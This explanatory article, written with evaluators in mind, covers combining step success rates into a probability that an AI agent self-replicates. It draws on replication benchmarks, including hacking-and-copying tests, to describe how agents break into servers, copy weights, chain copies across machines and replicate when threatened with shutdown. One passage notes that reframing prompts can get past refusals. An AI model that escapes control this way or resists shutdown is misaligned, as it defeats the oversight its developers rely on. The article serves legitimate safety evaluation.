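# Combining success rates on component tasks into one probability that an AI agent replicates itself

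## What self-replication tests measure and why their results are combined

In research on AI safety, self-replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it interact with its environment by running commands and using tools. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) call the harness "scaffolding" in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI systems watch for self-replication because the developer doesn't control a copy on someone else's hardware. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people have to disable every copy to stop an agent that spreads.

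The tests measure whether an agent can replicate itself, or complete one component of the task, when researchers tell it to. They don't measure whether it would try unprompted, so a probability calculated from their results is the probability that an agent replicates itself if it tries. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

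### The usual steps

Most accounts of replication divide it into four stages: getting resources, getting the weights, deploying them, and persisting. The agent needs a machine, which it can rent from a cloud provider (this takes money and often proof of identity) or break into. It has to copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to that machine. The weights of one model that Air and colleagues used take up about 119 gigabytes. The agent then installs the software that the model needs and starts the model and the harness. Finally, it has to keep the copy running and keep its own access to the machine.

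*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that covers most of this process. The researchers ran 32 models in the same harness and gave each resulting agent ten attempts. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated it a fresh container (a sort of lightweight virtual machine), move its weights and code there, install the necessary software packages, and start the model and the harness. The researchers had deliberately left some of the packages off the list that came with the code. An attempt counted as a success if both programs were running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. The attempt ended there, so the score doesn't measure how long a copy would survive once somebody tried to shut it down.

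If a company serves a model only over the internet, an agent running on that model has no access to its own weights, so evaluators give it a different model to copy. According to a comparison by Pan and colleagues, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had their agents transfer and start Mistral-7B, a small open model, while the nonprofit METR used the older GPT-J. Success in these tests means that the agent can install a language model on a new machine, which is most of the skill needed for self-replication, although the installed model is not a copy of the agent.

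### Success rates and their product

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, where an attempt is one run of the agent with a fixed limit on time or computation. It estimates the probability that another attempt under the same conditions would succeed.

Replication requires every step, and an agent that never obtains a machine never gets to copy anything onto it. For a later step the useful quantity is therefore its conditional rate, the probability of passing it given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones. Take an invented evaluation with two steps. The testers let an agent try 20 times to obtain a machine, and it succeeds 16 times. They then start it 20 times on a machine that they have obtained for it, with the weights still to be copied, and it copies them 14 times. The probability of passing both steps in a row is

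P(machine and weights) = P(machine) × P(weights | machine) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The vertical bar means "given". Out of 100 runs started from the beginning, about 80 would obtain a machine, and 70% of those, or about 56, would go on to copy the weights.

This rule of probability holds for any two events, including events that influence each other, because the second factor refers only to runs that passed the first step. The estimate can still go wrong if the testers use an unsuitable number for the second factor. In the invented evaluation, the 0.7 comes from a prepared state, an environment that the testers set up as if the agent had already passed the earlier step. An agent that had struggled to get a machine on its own might reach the second step with a less suitable machine, or with half its budget spent, and copy the weights less often.

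Benchmarks usually report an average over tasks, which is a poor measure of how often an agent completes a sequence of them. An agent with success rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 on four necessary steps averages 0.6 but never replicates. Højmark and colleagues observe that one mistake can derail a whole multi-step run, so a slight improvement in an agent's error rate can raise its overall performance dramatically. For example, an agent with a success rate of 0.8 on each of ten steps finishes 11% of the time, and this rises to 35% if its success rate on each step rises to 0.9.

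### Why evaluators test steps at all

The simplest way to estimate the probability of replication is to have the agent attempt the whole task many times, from the beginning and without help between steps, and count the successes. The success rate in these complete runs is an unbiased estimate, but the method becomes impractical when success is rare. An agent with success probability p needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once, which is two runs if p is 0.5 and a thousand if p is 0.001. Chance also affects the count. If p is 0.01, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

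Pan and colleagues allowed their larger models up to two hours per attempt on a server with eight graphics processors, and a researcher removed and rebuilt the containers after each attempt. For one model with a success rate of one in a thousand, a thousand two-hour attempts run back to back would occupy that server for 83 days and produce one success on average. Ten attempts per model are practical, but an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. A 5% success rate is too low for most uses, but it may be alarming in a safety assessment because an agent that fails can often try again.

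Splitting the task into steps reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a task with p = 0.001 consists of four equally hard steps. Each step then has a conditional success rate of about 0.18, so the first success at a step takes between five and six attempts on average. About 22 short attempts are therefore enough, on average, to see one success at every step, while one complete success takes about a thousand complete runs. A usable estimate needs more than one success per step, but the reduction remains very large. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains that evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each stage and run it a few times there because complete successes are rare. The step scores also show where an agent gets stuck, which failed complete runs do not if evaluators record only the final result.

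A second reason, which would remain even if computing were cheaper, is that some steps affect the real world in ways no responsible tester can permit. The tasks in RepliBench, AISI's collection of replication tests, include passing the "know your customer" checks that guard access to financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. Citing ethical reasons, Pan and colleagues wrote a small login service modelled on Google's cloud, ran it on their local network, and gave the agent the credentials in its instructions. This tests whether an agent can follow a login procedure, but not how it would get an account in the first place. A tester has to study that separately and then combine the results.

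### From the first autonomy tests to complete runs

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The agents solved only the easiest of 12 tasks, and human overseers simulated some of the real-world results. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method, which multiplies success rates on ordered parts of a task to estimate the chance of finishing it. In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, whose 20 groups of tasks cover the four stages of replication but, as Air and colleagues note, test each capability separately rather than together in one run. The same year, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of their 32 agents, each of which had received access to the target machine, made complete copies of themselves.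 By May 2026, Air and colleagues' agents had broken into a server and installed a working model there in up to 81% of the attempts that the agent did not refuse.

AISI's trends report gives the longest series of step scores. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to replicate onto a machine and keep their access to it. AISI thought agents were unlikely to succeed under real conditions at the time, because they would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI added that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

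The 60% is an average success rate over separate tasks, not the probability of replication, which also depends on how many of the tasks an agent has to pass. If replication took four steps and an agent passed each 60% of the time, it would replicate in 13% of complete runs. If it had to pass all 11 tasks at the same rate, it would replicate in 0.4%. Either probability could be lower still if the agent did well on early steps and poorly on late ones, because the product of rates with a given average is largest when they are all equal.

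Those scores end in summer 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The newest evidence comes from different tests at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which studied replication across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters (learned numbers) or fewer can already complete many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated end to end in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

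Their remark about small models has two possible explanations, and only a combined estimate can distinguish them. Multiplication alone may explain it, since an agent that passes each of four steps 80% of the time looks competent at every step but fails 59% of its complete runs. Or the agent may do worse at a step when it gets there on its own than when a tester starts it there, so complete runs would succeed less often than the product of the step scores predicts. The shortfall from multiplication disappears as step scores approach 100%, but the second kind could persist because the step scores do not measure it.

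### What complete runs leave out

Agents now replicate in complete runs, so some narrow questions can be answered without combining success rates on separate steps, as was needed with weaker models. For example, to find out whether a given agent can take over a known, poorly defended server and start a model on it, researchers can run the whole task a few dozen times and count the successes.

The complete runs so far start partway along the chain of steps. Air and colleagues named the target in the agent's instructions, so they did not test whether an agent could find suitable machines on the open internet. They suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding reachable, exploitable servers with graphics processors. Their agents stole access to machines, so the runs did not show whether the agents could have earned the money to rent it. Anthropic removed some security steps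 from its simplified tests, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

The success rate of such a run is therefore a conditional rate, the probability that the agent replicates given that somebody has found it a target or supplied it with a login. To get the probability for the whole task, an evaluator must multiply this rate by the success rate for the earlier steps. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs against a named server, and finds such a server in one search out of ten (an invented figure), replicates 8% of the time if it gets one search and one run. Almost all of the uncertainty in that 8% comes from the search, which the complete run skipped.

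## Deciding which event the probability describes

The 8% in that example applies to an agent that gets one search and one run. With ten searches, each followed by a run if it finds a server, the same agent would replicate 57% of the time. Anyone who calculates a probability of replication therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent starts with, what counts as success, how much time or computation the agent may use, and whether the number refers to one attempt, to a campaign (all the attempts one agent makes until it succeeds, it gives up or someone stops it), or to a share of agents.

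To see the choices at work, suppose that the invented evaluation of machines and weights has two more steps. From prepared states, the agent starts the model in 10 of 20 attempts and keeps it running in 12 of 20. Together with the 16 and 14 successes on the earlier steps, that gives

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168.

If multiplying these rates is valid, 16.8% is the probability that one complete run, starting without a machine, ends with a copy that keeps running for as long as the testers required. The agent has a higher probability of ever replicating if it can try again, and a lower probability of producing a copy that goes on to make another copy.

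### Palisade Research's test of hacking and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published counts as well as percentages, so readers can recalculate the results under different definitions. Each run used two containers on an isolated network. One held the agent and the weights to be copied, and the other ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw and no other defences. The prompt named the target and told the agent to take control of it, extract its login credentials and install a copy there, but the agent had to find the flaw itself.

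The researchers tracked eight milestones. The four for the break-in were finding the web application, obtaining a username and password, logging in to the machine, and getting root access (full administrative control). The four for copying were finding the model files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the target, and getting an answer from it. A run that reached the last milestone counted as a success whether or not the copy could go on to replicate.

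Agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights. They worked in pairs to avoid running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. One agent broke in and then launched another to do the copying. Agents running on Claude and GPT models did the whole task alone and copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B rather than their own.

The table gives the results against the first target.

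| Agent's model | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 (81%) | 40 (72.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 (33%) | 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 (33%) | 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 47 (19%) | 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 (16%) | 43 (14%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 31 (13%) | 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 36 (6%) | 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 85 (0%) | 127 (0%) |
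| GPT-5 | 0 | 47 (0%) | 50 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 25 (0%) | 26 (0%) |

Claude's rate without refusals rose from 6% to 81% between models that Anthropic released in May 2025 and February 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the table is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but it still shows how much a rate depends on its definition.

### Starting state, budget and unit

Pan and colleagues' agents already had a login, so they didn't have to break in as Palisade's agents did. Their two best agents, one of them running on Qwen2.5-32B from September 2024, succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer model of about the same size, succeeded in 33% of its runs in Palisade's test. This lower figure doesn't show that small models got worse at replicating, because it includes runs that failed at the break-in. Of the 28 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B obtained root access,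 16 (57%) ended with a working copy, and the samples are too small to distinguish 57% from 70%.

Pan and colleagues set time limits of 40 minutes for the smaller models and two hours for the larger ones, based mainly on how long the files took to transfer. They likened these limits to the time before a human supervisor notices that an AI is escaping. Real supervisors can be slower. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion, which is enough time for 240 to 480 consecutive attempts if each takes 30 to 60 minutes, as replication did in their test.

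Which failures count also depends on the test's limits. When one of Palisade's agents accepted the task and launched its partner but still failed, the usual cause was a transfer that timed out or a model that ran out of context. Air and colleagues don't regard either as a limit on capability. These runs count as failures if the question is what the agent does within the test's limits. But the recorded success rate is probably too low to serve as an upper bound on what the agent could do, so an evaluator who wants one has to repeat the runs with looser limits.

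Even a budget of "20 attempts" is ambiguous, because it can mean 20 complete runs or 20 tries at single steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count every try at a single step, so a complete run that fails at the third step uses up three. In the invented evaluation, a complete run takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.56 + 0.28 = 2.64 tries on average, because only 80% of runs reach the second step, 56% the third and 28% the fourth. If the agent starts over after every failure and all tries are independent, it replicates with probability 97% within 20 complete runs, but 75% within 20 tries at single steps.

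Some published figures are shares of agents or hardware types, not of attempts. Pan and colleagues' 34% is the share of agents (11 of 32) that succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so it isn't comparable to GPT-5.4's 33%, and including weaker models would lower it. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested (89%). Converting that share into the probability of success on a random household device would require knowing how common each type is and how reliably the model succeeds on each.

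### What refusals do to the denominator

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and made 12 working copies in the other 36. That is 33% of the runs without a refusal and 15% of all runs. Both figures are correct, and a simple product connects them:

P(copy) = P(no refusal) × P(copy | no refusal) = 36/82 × 12/36 = 0.44 × 0.33 = 0.15.

Including refusals in the denominator lowers the rate for Qwen3.5-122B from 19% to 7%, because it refused in 77 of 124 runs. It also changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B tie when refusals are excluded, but Qwen3.6-27B has the higher rate when they are included, at 27% to 15%.

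The rate without refusals is the better measure of capability. It is the right rate for an agent that pursues replication on its own initiative, or for a person who has found a way around the refusals. Air and colleagues point out that further training can remove an open-weight model's safety training, and that the Qwen models refused inconsistently. Presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get past the refusals. The rate over all runs measures only how often one request in Palisade's wording produces a copy.

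How often a model refuses depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Palisade used 22 versions of the prompt, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs on the first target, none of 114 runs on the second, and 78% of 421 runs in the third stage of the experiment. Air and colleagues attribute the high rate in the third stage to the target's name, which appeared in the prompt, and they added an alternative target for that reason. An overall rate averages over the prompts the researchers used, whereas someone who wanted a copy would keep the wording that worked. Refusing also takes an agent much less time than copying 119 gigabytes, so in a campaign with a time limit, refusals would hold the agent back less than the gap between 15% and 33% implies.

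Leaving out refusals also has a weakness, because the resulting rate applies to an agent that never refuses only if the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the others. These data don't show whether they would have. The rates could differ if, for example, the agent refuses most often under the prompts that give it the most useful information, or the least.

### Whether an agent would try

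Every Palisade prompt told the agent to replicate, so even the rate over all runs reflects compliance with an instruction. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would replicate without being told to. They put agents in charge of an online service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops containers on them. Each of 21 models got ten trials in each of two situations. In one, heavy traffic overloaded the service, and starting more copies was a sensible response. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting copies down while the agent was under instructions to keep the service available.

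Zhang and colleagues recorded how often an agent made at least one new copy, as well as its "overuse rate", the share of trials in which it made more copies than the task required. Under heavy traffic, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but Qwen made too many copies every time and Claude never did. A capability score would not show this difference. Under the threat of termination, Claude made too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen in none. An inclination measured in one situation may therefore be a poor predictor of an agent's behavior in another.

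These replication rates aren't comparable with Palisade's. In the heavy-traffic trials, making a copy took one command to the cluster's software, which carried out the remaining steps, so a perfect score isn't evidence that an agent can break into a server or install a model by hand. Some of the behavioural findings also rest on very few trials. When Zhang and colleagues forbade OpenAI's o4-mini to use cluster resources, its replication rate rose from two trials in ten to three after they added a threat of shutdown. They interpret this result as survival pressure overriding the ban.

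The probability that an agent replicates without instructions is the probability that it tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. Both factors have to come from the same situation, so Zhang and colleagues' rates cannot be multiplied by Palisade's. We have hardly any basis for estimating how often agents would try in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues saw agents copy themselves to another machine after learning, during an unrelated task, that people meant to shut them down, but they built that scenario to find out whether this could happen.

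### A copy that answers and a copy that carries on

Installing a model that answers a request is a weaker result than producing an agent that can repeat the whole task. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models mathematically how populations of agents grow and counts a new member only if it is active and can help to add others. Copied weights or a captured machine don't count by themselves. Palisade's first-target rates use the weaker criterion, and for Claude and GPT the difference is large. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but the model it installed was Qwen3.5-122B, so any further replication would depend on Qwen's abilities.

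Palisade separately tested later "hops", in which a copy becomes the attacker. It saved the complete state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, started an agent there, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. These agents succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). At the third hop, agents starting from a copy of a copy succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which they didn't refuse (6%), or 1% of all 421 runs. The targets changed at every hop, so the decline from 19% to 9% to 6% doesn't show that copies deteriorate.

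All the later-hop runs began from a copy that worked, so their rates are conditional on success at the earlier hops. A chain of three hops needs all three successes. If each agent made a single attempt, and refusals didn't count, the probability would be

9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 900. Over all runs, refusals included, it would be about one in 11,000. Copies that could try repeatedly would do much better than this. On the other hand, the researchers' software launched the agent at each hop in most of these runs, which a copy in the wild would have to manage for itself. In a variant where the copying agent had to launch the next attacker too, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. Air and colleagues call this close to the ordinary first-hop rate. It is actually about a third of it, although with two successes the difference could be chance.

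They also ran one chain without such help. Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. They had configured each machine so that the next target was reachable under the same name, so the agents didn't have to search for it. At this model's first-hop rate of 33%, three single attempts in a row would all succeed about 4% of the time. The experiment proves that an unaided chain is possible, but a single run can't establish how often one would succeed.

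### Probability of replicating and number of copies

The probability that an agent replicates can't exceed 1, however many copies it makes. In Zhang and colleagues' heavy-traffic trials, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a replication frequency of 100%, but Qwen created 66 copies over its ten trials and Claude created 20.

Whether a population of agents spreads depends on the average number of copies each agent makes before it stops working. An agent that makes n attempts, each with success probability p, and keeps going after a success makes n × p copies on average. With the invented evaluation's 16.8% per attempt, five independent attempts give 5 × 0.168 = 0.84 copies. Such an agent has a 60% chance of making at least one copy, but its lineage eventually dies out. A hundred of these agents would make about 84 copies, which would make about 71, and so on down to zero. Counting all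 generations, each original agent would produce 5.25 copies on average.

An agent that makes ten attempts produces 1.68 copies on average, so a hundred agents produce about 168 copies, which in turn produce about 282. The population tends to grow when the average is above one, and this agent needs six attempts to exceed that. Even with ten attempts, a lineage that starts from one agent dies out 27% of the time, most often because the first agent fails all ten. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same rule to harmful behaviour that passes from one agent's session to another's. Below an average of one, the expected size of an outbreak is finite, and above it a large outbreak has some chance of happening. All of this assumes that every copy is as capable as its parent and makes as many attempts.

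Defenders affect the outcome by changing how many attempts a copy gets. Crawley and Tanaka express this as a critical success probability, which equals the fraction of agents lost during one round of attempts divided by the number of copies that a success adds. Suppose a success adds one copy, and the invented agent's tested success probability is 16.8%. If defenders remove a fifth of the agents each round, the critical value is 20% and the agent's population shrinks. If they remove a tenth, the critical value is 10% and the population grows, even though the agent is no more capable. The test alone can't show which will happen, because it doesn't measure losses.

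A success rate for one agent working alone doesn't carry over to a group that shares its discoveries. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a joint attempt is more likely to succeed when the group is larger, so a large population can grow even if a small population of the same agents would shrink. In one of their illustrations, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to avoid shrinking, and the population starts to grow once it exceeds about 463 agents. The numbers are hypothetical, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that real agents are near such a threshold.

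Palisade used an online simulator to convert its measured success rates into numbers of copies. Users can set the number of targets, the network speed, the time available and the success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, a scenario with the measured rates and unlimited targets produced 13,000 copies from Claude Opus within twelve hours. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If every agent makes one attempt per 45-minute round and 81% succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round, and the sixteen rounds in twelve hours give 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,300.

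This calculation treats every copy as another Opus, but in the experiments Opus installed Qwen. If each Qwen copy succeeds 19% of the time, which is Qwen's first-hop rate, the same sixteen rounds yield about 65 copies on average. The supply of targets matters at least as much, because later copies would have to find thousands of vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. The researchers describe the simulation as an upper limit.

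It also leaves out most of what defenders would do. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thought the results might look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through such a network for every new host would be very conspicuous. Smaller models would be easier to hide but may spread more slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices might take days to double, whereas the simulated one doubled about every 53 minutes.

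In an experiment with a fixed number of targets, that number limits how many copies can be counted. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, which runs language models on the computers it captures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of fifteen seven-day campaigns on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines. The worm replicated to 20.4 machines on average and reached up to seven generations. Dividing that average by 33 gives the share of machines reached in a week on that network, 62%. Calculating the success rate per attempt would require knowing how many attempts the worm made.

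## Splitting replication into steps and multiplying their success rates

Once an evaluator has settled on an event, such as one complete run that ends with a working copy, the step scores combine by the chain rule of probability. The earlier product for machine and weights was its two-step case. To see why it works for longer lists, suppose that 1,000 complete runs of the invented four-step evaluation turn out exactly as its rates predict. Then 800 runs obtain a machine, 560 of them copy the weights, 280 of those start the model, and 168 keep it running. The share of runs that finish is

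168/1000 = 800/1000 × 560/800 × 280/560 × 168/280 = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. In general, if S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ stand for passing each of n steps,

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

The formula comes from applying the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), once for each step after the first. As in the two-step case, the steps don't have to be independent. The formula gives the probability of replication if the agent replicates exactly when it passes every step on the list, and if each rate is the success rate among runs that passed all the earlier steps without help.

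In their milestone method, Phuong and colleagues start the agent from a prepared state for each step, estimate its probability of completing that step, and multiply the probabilities, as in the invented evaluation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that the agents had ten attempts per step on self-proliferation tasks, and they trace the underlying idea to multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951.

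### Why an average or an index is not the probability

The four invented rates average 65%, almost four times their product of 16.8%. The average also depends on how the testers divide the task into steps. If they counted logging in to the new machine as a fifth step, and the agent always succeeded at it, the average would rise to 72% while the product stayed the same.

A geometric mean is more useful because a reader who knows the number of steps can recover the probability from it, provided it includes only conditional success rates. For the invented evaluation, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.168, or 64%, and raising it to the fourth power gives back the product.

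The best-known index of this kind for self-replication also covers much besides self-replication. In *SOCK* (2025), Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues gave eight models one attempt each at five tasks: copying their own code into the current folder, starting a local process, leaving a hidden process running, scheduling a regular relaunch, and copying their code into a neighbouring container. The models passed in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. This is coincidentally also 65%, and it too isn't the probability of any outcome of a single run. Three models passed all five tasks, one passed three, and four passed two.

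The five SOCK tasks don't form a chain. The agent starts each one with no memory of the others, and it can do the last task without having done the first four. The last task ends when the code arrives in the other container, so the agent never has to start the code there, and no task involves buying computing power. Even a correctly computed product of the five success rates would therefore leave out most of replication.

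Raizada and colleagues summarize each model in an "R-score" from 0 to 100. For every attempt, they multiply factors for success, replication depth, speed, stealth, and the quality of reasoning and tool use, then reduce the result if the agent used a lot of resources. They combine the tasks with a geometric mean. A failed attempt can still earn up to half of the success factor for partial progress, while a successful attempt that takes exactly the baseline time loses half of its score for speed. As a result, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 7.58 despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. They attribute Gemini's low score to working slowly and using many resources on two of the tasks. The R-score may be useful for comparing efficiency, but it can't be converted back into a success probability.

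### What step counts from complete runs add

In its test of hacking and copying, Palisade recorded how far every complete run got. The table shows how far Qwen3.5-122B got in the 47 first-target runs in which it didn't refuse. It lists nine steps instead of Palisade's eight milestones because it counts the launch of the copying agent separately.

| Step | Runs that passed it | Share of runs that passed the previous step |
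|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 47 | |
| Found the web application | 45 | 96% |
| Obtained a username and password | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in | 31 | 91% |
| Got root access | 30 | 97% |
| Launched the copying agent | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model files | 12 | 80% |
| Transferred the weights | 9 | 75% |
| Started the model | 9 | 100% |
| Got an answer from it | 9 | 100% |

The nine percentages average 85%. Their product is

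45/47 × 34/45 × 31/34 × 30/31 × 15/30 × 12/15 × 9/12 × 9/9 × 9/9 = 9/47 = 19%.

Everything between the 47 and the 9 cancels, so multiplying rates from the same set of runs gives the same overall success rate, with exactly the same uncertainty, as dividing successes by runs directly. The nine-factor product contains no more evidence about the whole task than nine successes in 47 runs, although it may look better supported.

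The counts are still useful for finding where runs fail. The largest loss came at the handover, where half of the runs with root access never launched the copying agent. Only 19% of all runs started the model, but this reflects failures at earlier steps, because every run that transferred the weights also started the model. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of security agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing information it had found earlier because it mostly failed to reach the point where it had something to reuse. The paper recommends reporting the overall success rate together with each step's success rate among the runs that reached it.

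To estimate the probability of the whole task more precisely, evaluators need extra attempts at the late steps, which few complete runs reach. In the invented evaluation, only 28% of complete runs reach the last step, keeping the model running, so the testers would need about 71 complete runs to see 20 attempts at it. If they start from a prepared state, they need only 20 runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the steps together make up the task, the product of the success rates from n attempts at each step has a variance no larger than that of the success rate from n complete runs.

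Extra attempts and complete runs can go into one estimate. As an invented extension of Palisade's test, imagine that the researchers had launched the copying agent 50 more times on machines that were already under its control, and that 25 of these attempts produced a working copy. Together with the 9 successes among the 15 copying agents in the real runs, that makes 34 out of 65. The estimate for the whole task becomes

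15/47 × 34/65 = 0.32 × 0.52 = 0.17.

The second factor is now estimated from 65 attempts instead of 15. The first is still estimated from 47 runs, so a sixth or seventh batch of copying attempts would do little to improve the combined estimate.

### Human-made starting points and the agent's own

Pooling those 50 attempts with the real ones assumes that they began on machines in much the same condition as those the agent took over itself. Whether they did depends on who made the starting point. Testers can prepare it by hand, as Phuong and colleagues did with what evaluators call a "golden" solution, or they can save the state the agent reached by passing the earlier steps.

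Højmark and colleagues ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone and saved the full text of every run that passed, along with the number of messages it had left. They then made 100 attempts at the second milestone, each time picking one of those successful runs at random and letting the agent continue it with the remaining messages. They repeated this for every later milestone. Good and bad starting points therefore occur about as often as they do in real runs, as the conditional rate in the chain rule requires.

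Such sampling requires successful attempts. If only three attempts out of 20 obtain a machine, every later attempt starts from one of those three machines, and a quirk of any one machine affects a third of the results. If no attempt succeeds, the testers have to build the starting state themselves.

Saving and restoring a state also takes work. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted software-repair agents from many points within their own failed runs to measure the chance of success from each point. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh container and checked after every command that the result matched the original. This worked for 70 of 94 runs (74%). In the rest, the commands printed values that changed each time they were executed. Tracing one failed run took 331 continuations on average. An evaluator who needs only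 one starting point per step needs far fewer, and can save a snapshot of the machine, as Palisade did between hops, instead of replaying commands. But a snapshot can't restore anything outside the machine, such as the agent's account with a cloud provider.

A hand-made state avoids these problems at the price of measuring something slightly different. Returning to the invented evaluation, suppose that the testers' machine has a fast connection, on which the agent copies the weights 70% of the time. Half of the machines that the agent obtains for itself are just as good, and the other half have slow connections, on which it succeeds 30% of the time. The conditional rate is then 50%, and the probability of replication falls from 16.8% to

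0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. An agent that starts on a machine someone else set up has to find out where everything is, which it would already know if it had set up the machine itself.

The best measurements of this difference come from software repair. In *ChainSWE* (2026), Jin, Tung and colleagues gave agents 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long. In one condition, agents started each bug from a codebase in which human developers had already fixed all the earlier ones. In the other, they started from the codebase as they had left it after the previous bug. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing their context.

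That comparison exaggerates the problem with multiplying step scores, because agents in the second condition carried on after failing to fix a bug. The 36.5% therefore includes attempts made after a failure, which the chain rule excludes. The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug is a fairer test. It was 20.0% when each bug started from the developers' code, the result separate tests would predict, and 17.0% when the agents built on their own work. Starting from the developers' code overstated success by less than a fifth in relative terms, and in two of the 21 combinations of model and context management it understated success. Cubing the 36.5% as if it were a conditional rate would instead predict that agents complete 5% of the chains, less than a third of the actual 17.0%.

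*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in longer projects, from scores above 80% on separate development tasks to 38% at best when the agent kept building on its own code. The score, averaged over tasks, combines how much of the new functionality works with how much existing functionality survives. The drop is evidence that an agent's earlier code can badly hamper its later work in a long project, but it is little evidence of how inaccurate a product of success rates would be. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding comparison for replication.

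Evaluators who want only an upper limit need a weaker condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that the success rate from the prepared state be at least as high as the agent's chance of success at that step in deployment, whatever has happened before. They call this the "transport assumption" and note that the step tests do not check it. Preparing the machine generously helps to meet this requirement.

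### Routes and steps missing from the list

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the wrong probability if the list of steps is wrong, even if each rate is measured perfectly. The product includes only runs that follow the listed steps, so it is too low when the agent can replicate another way.

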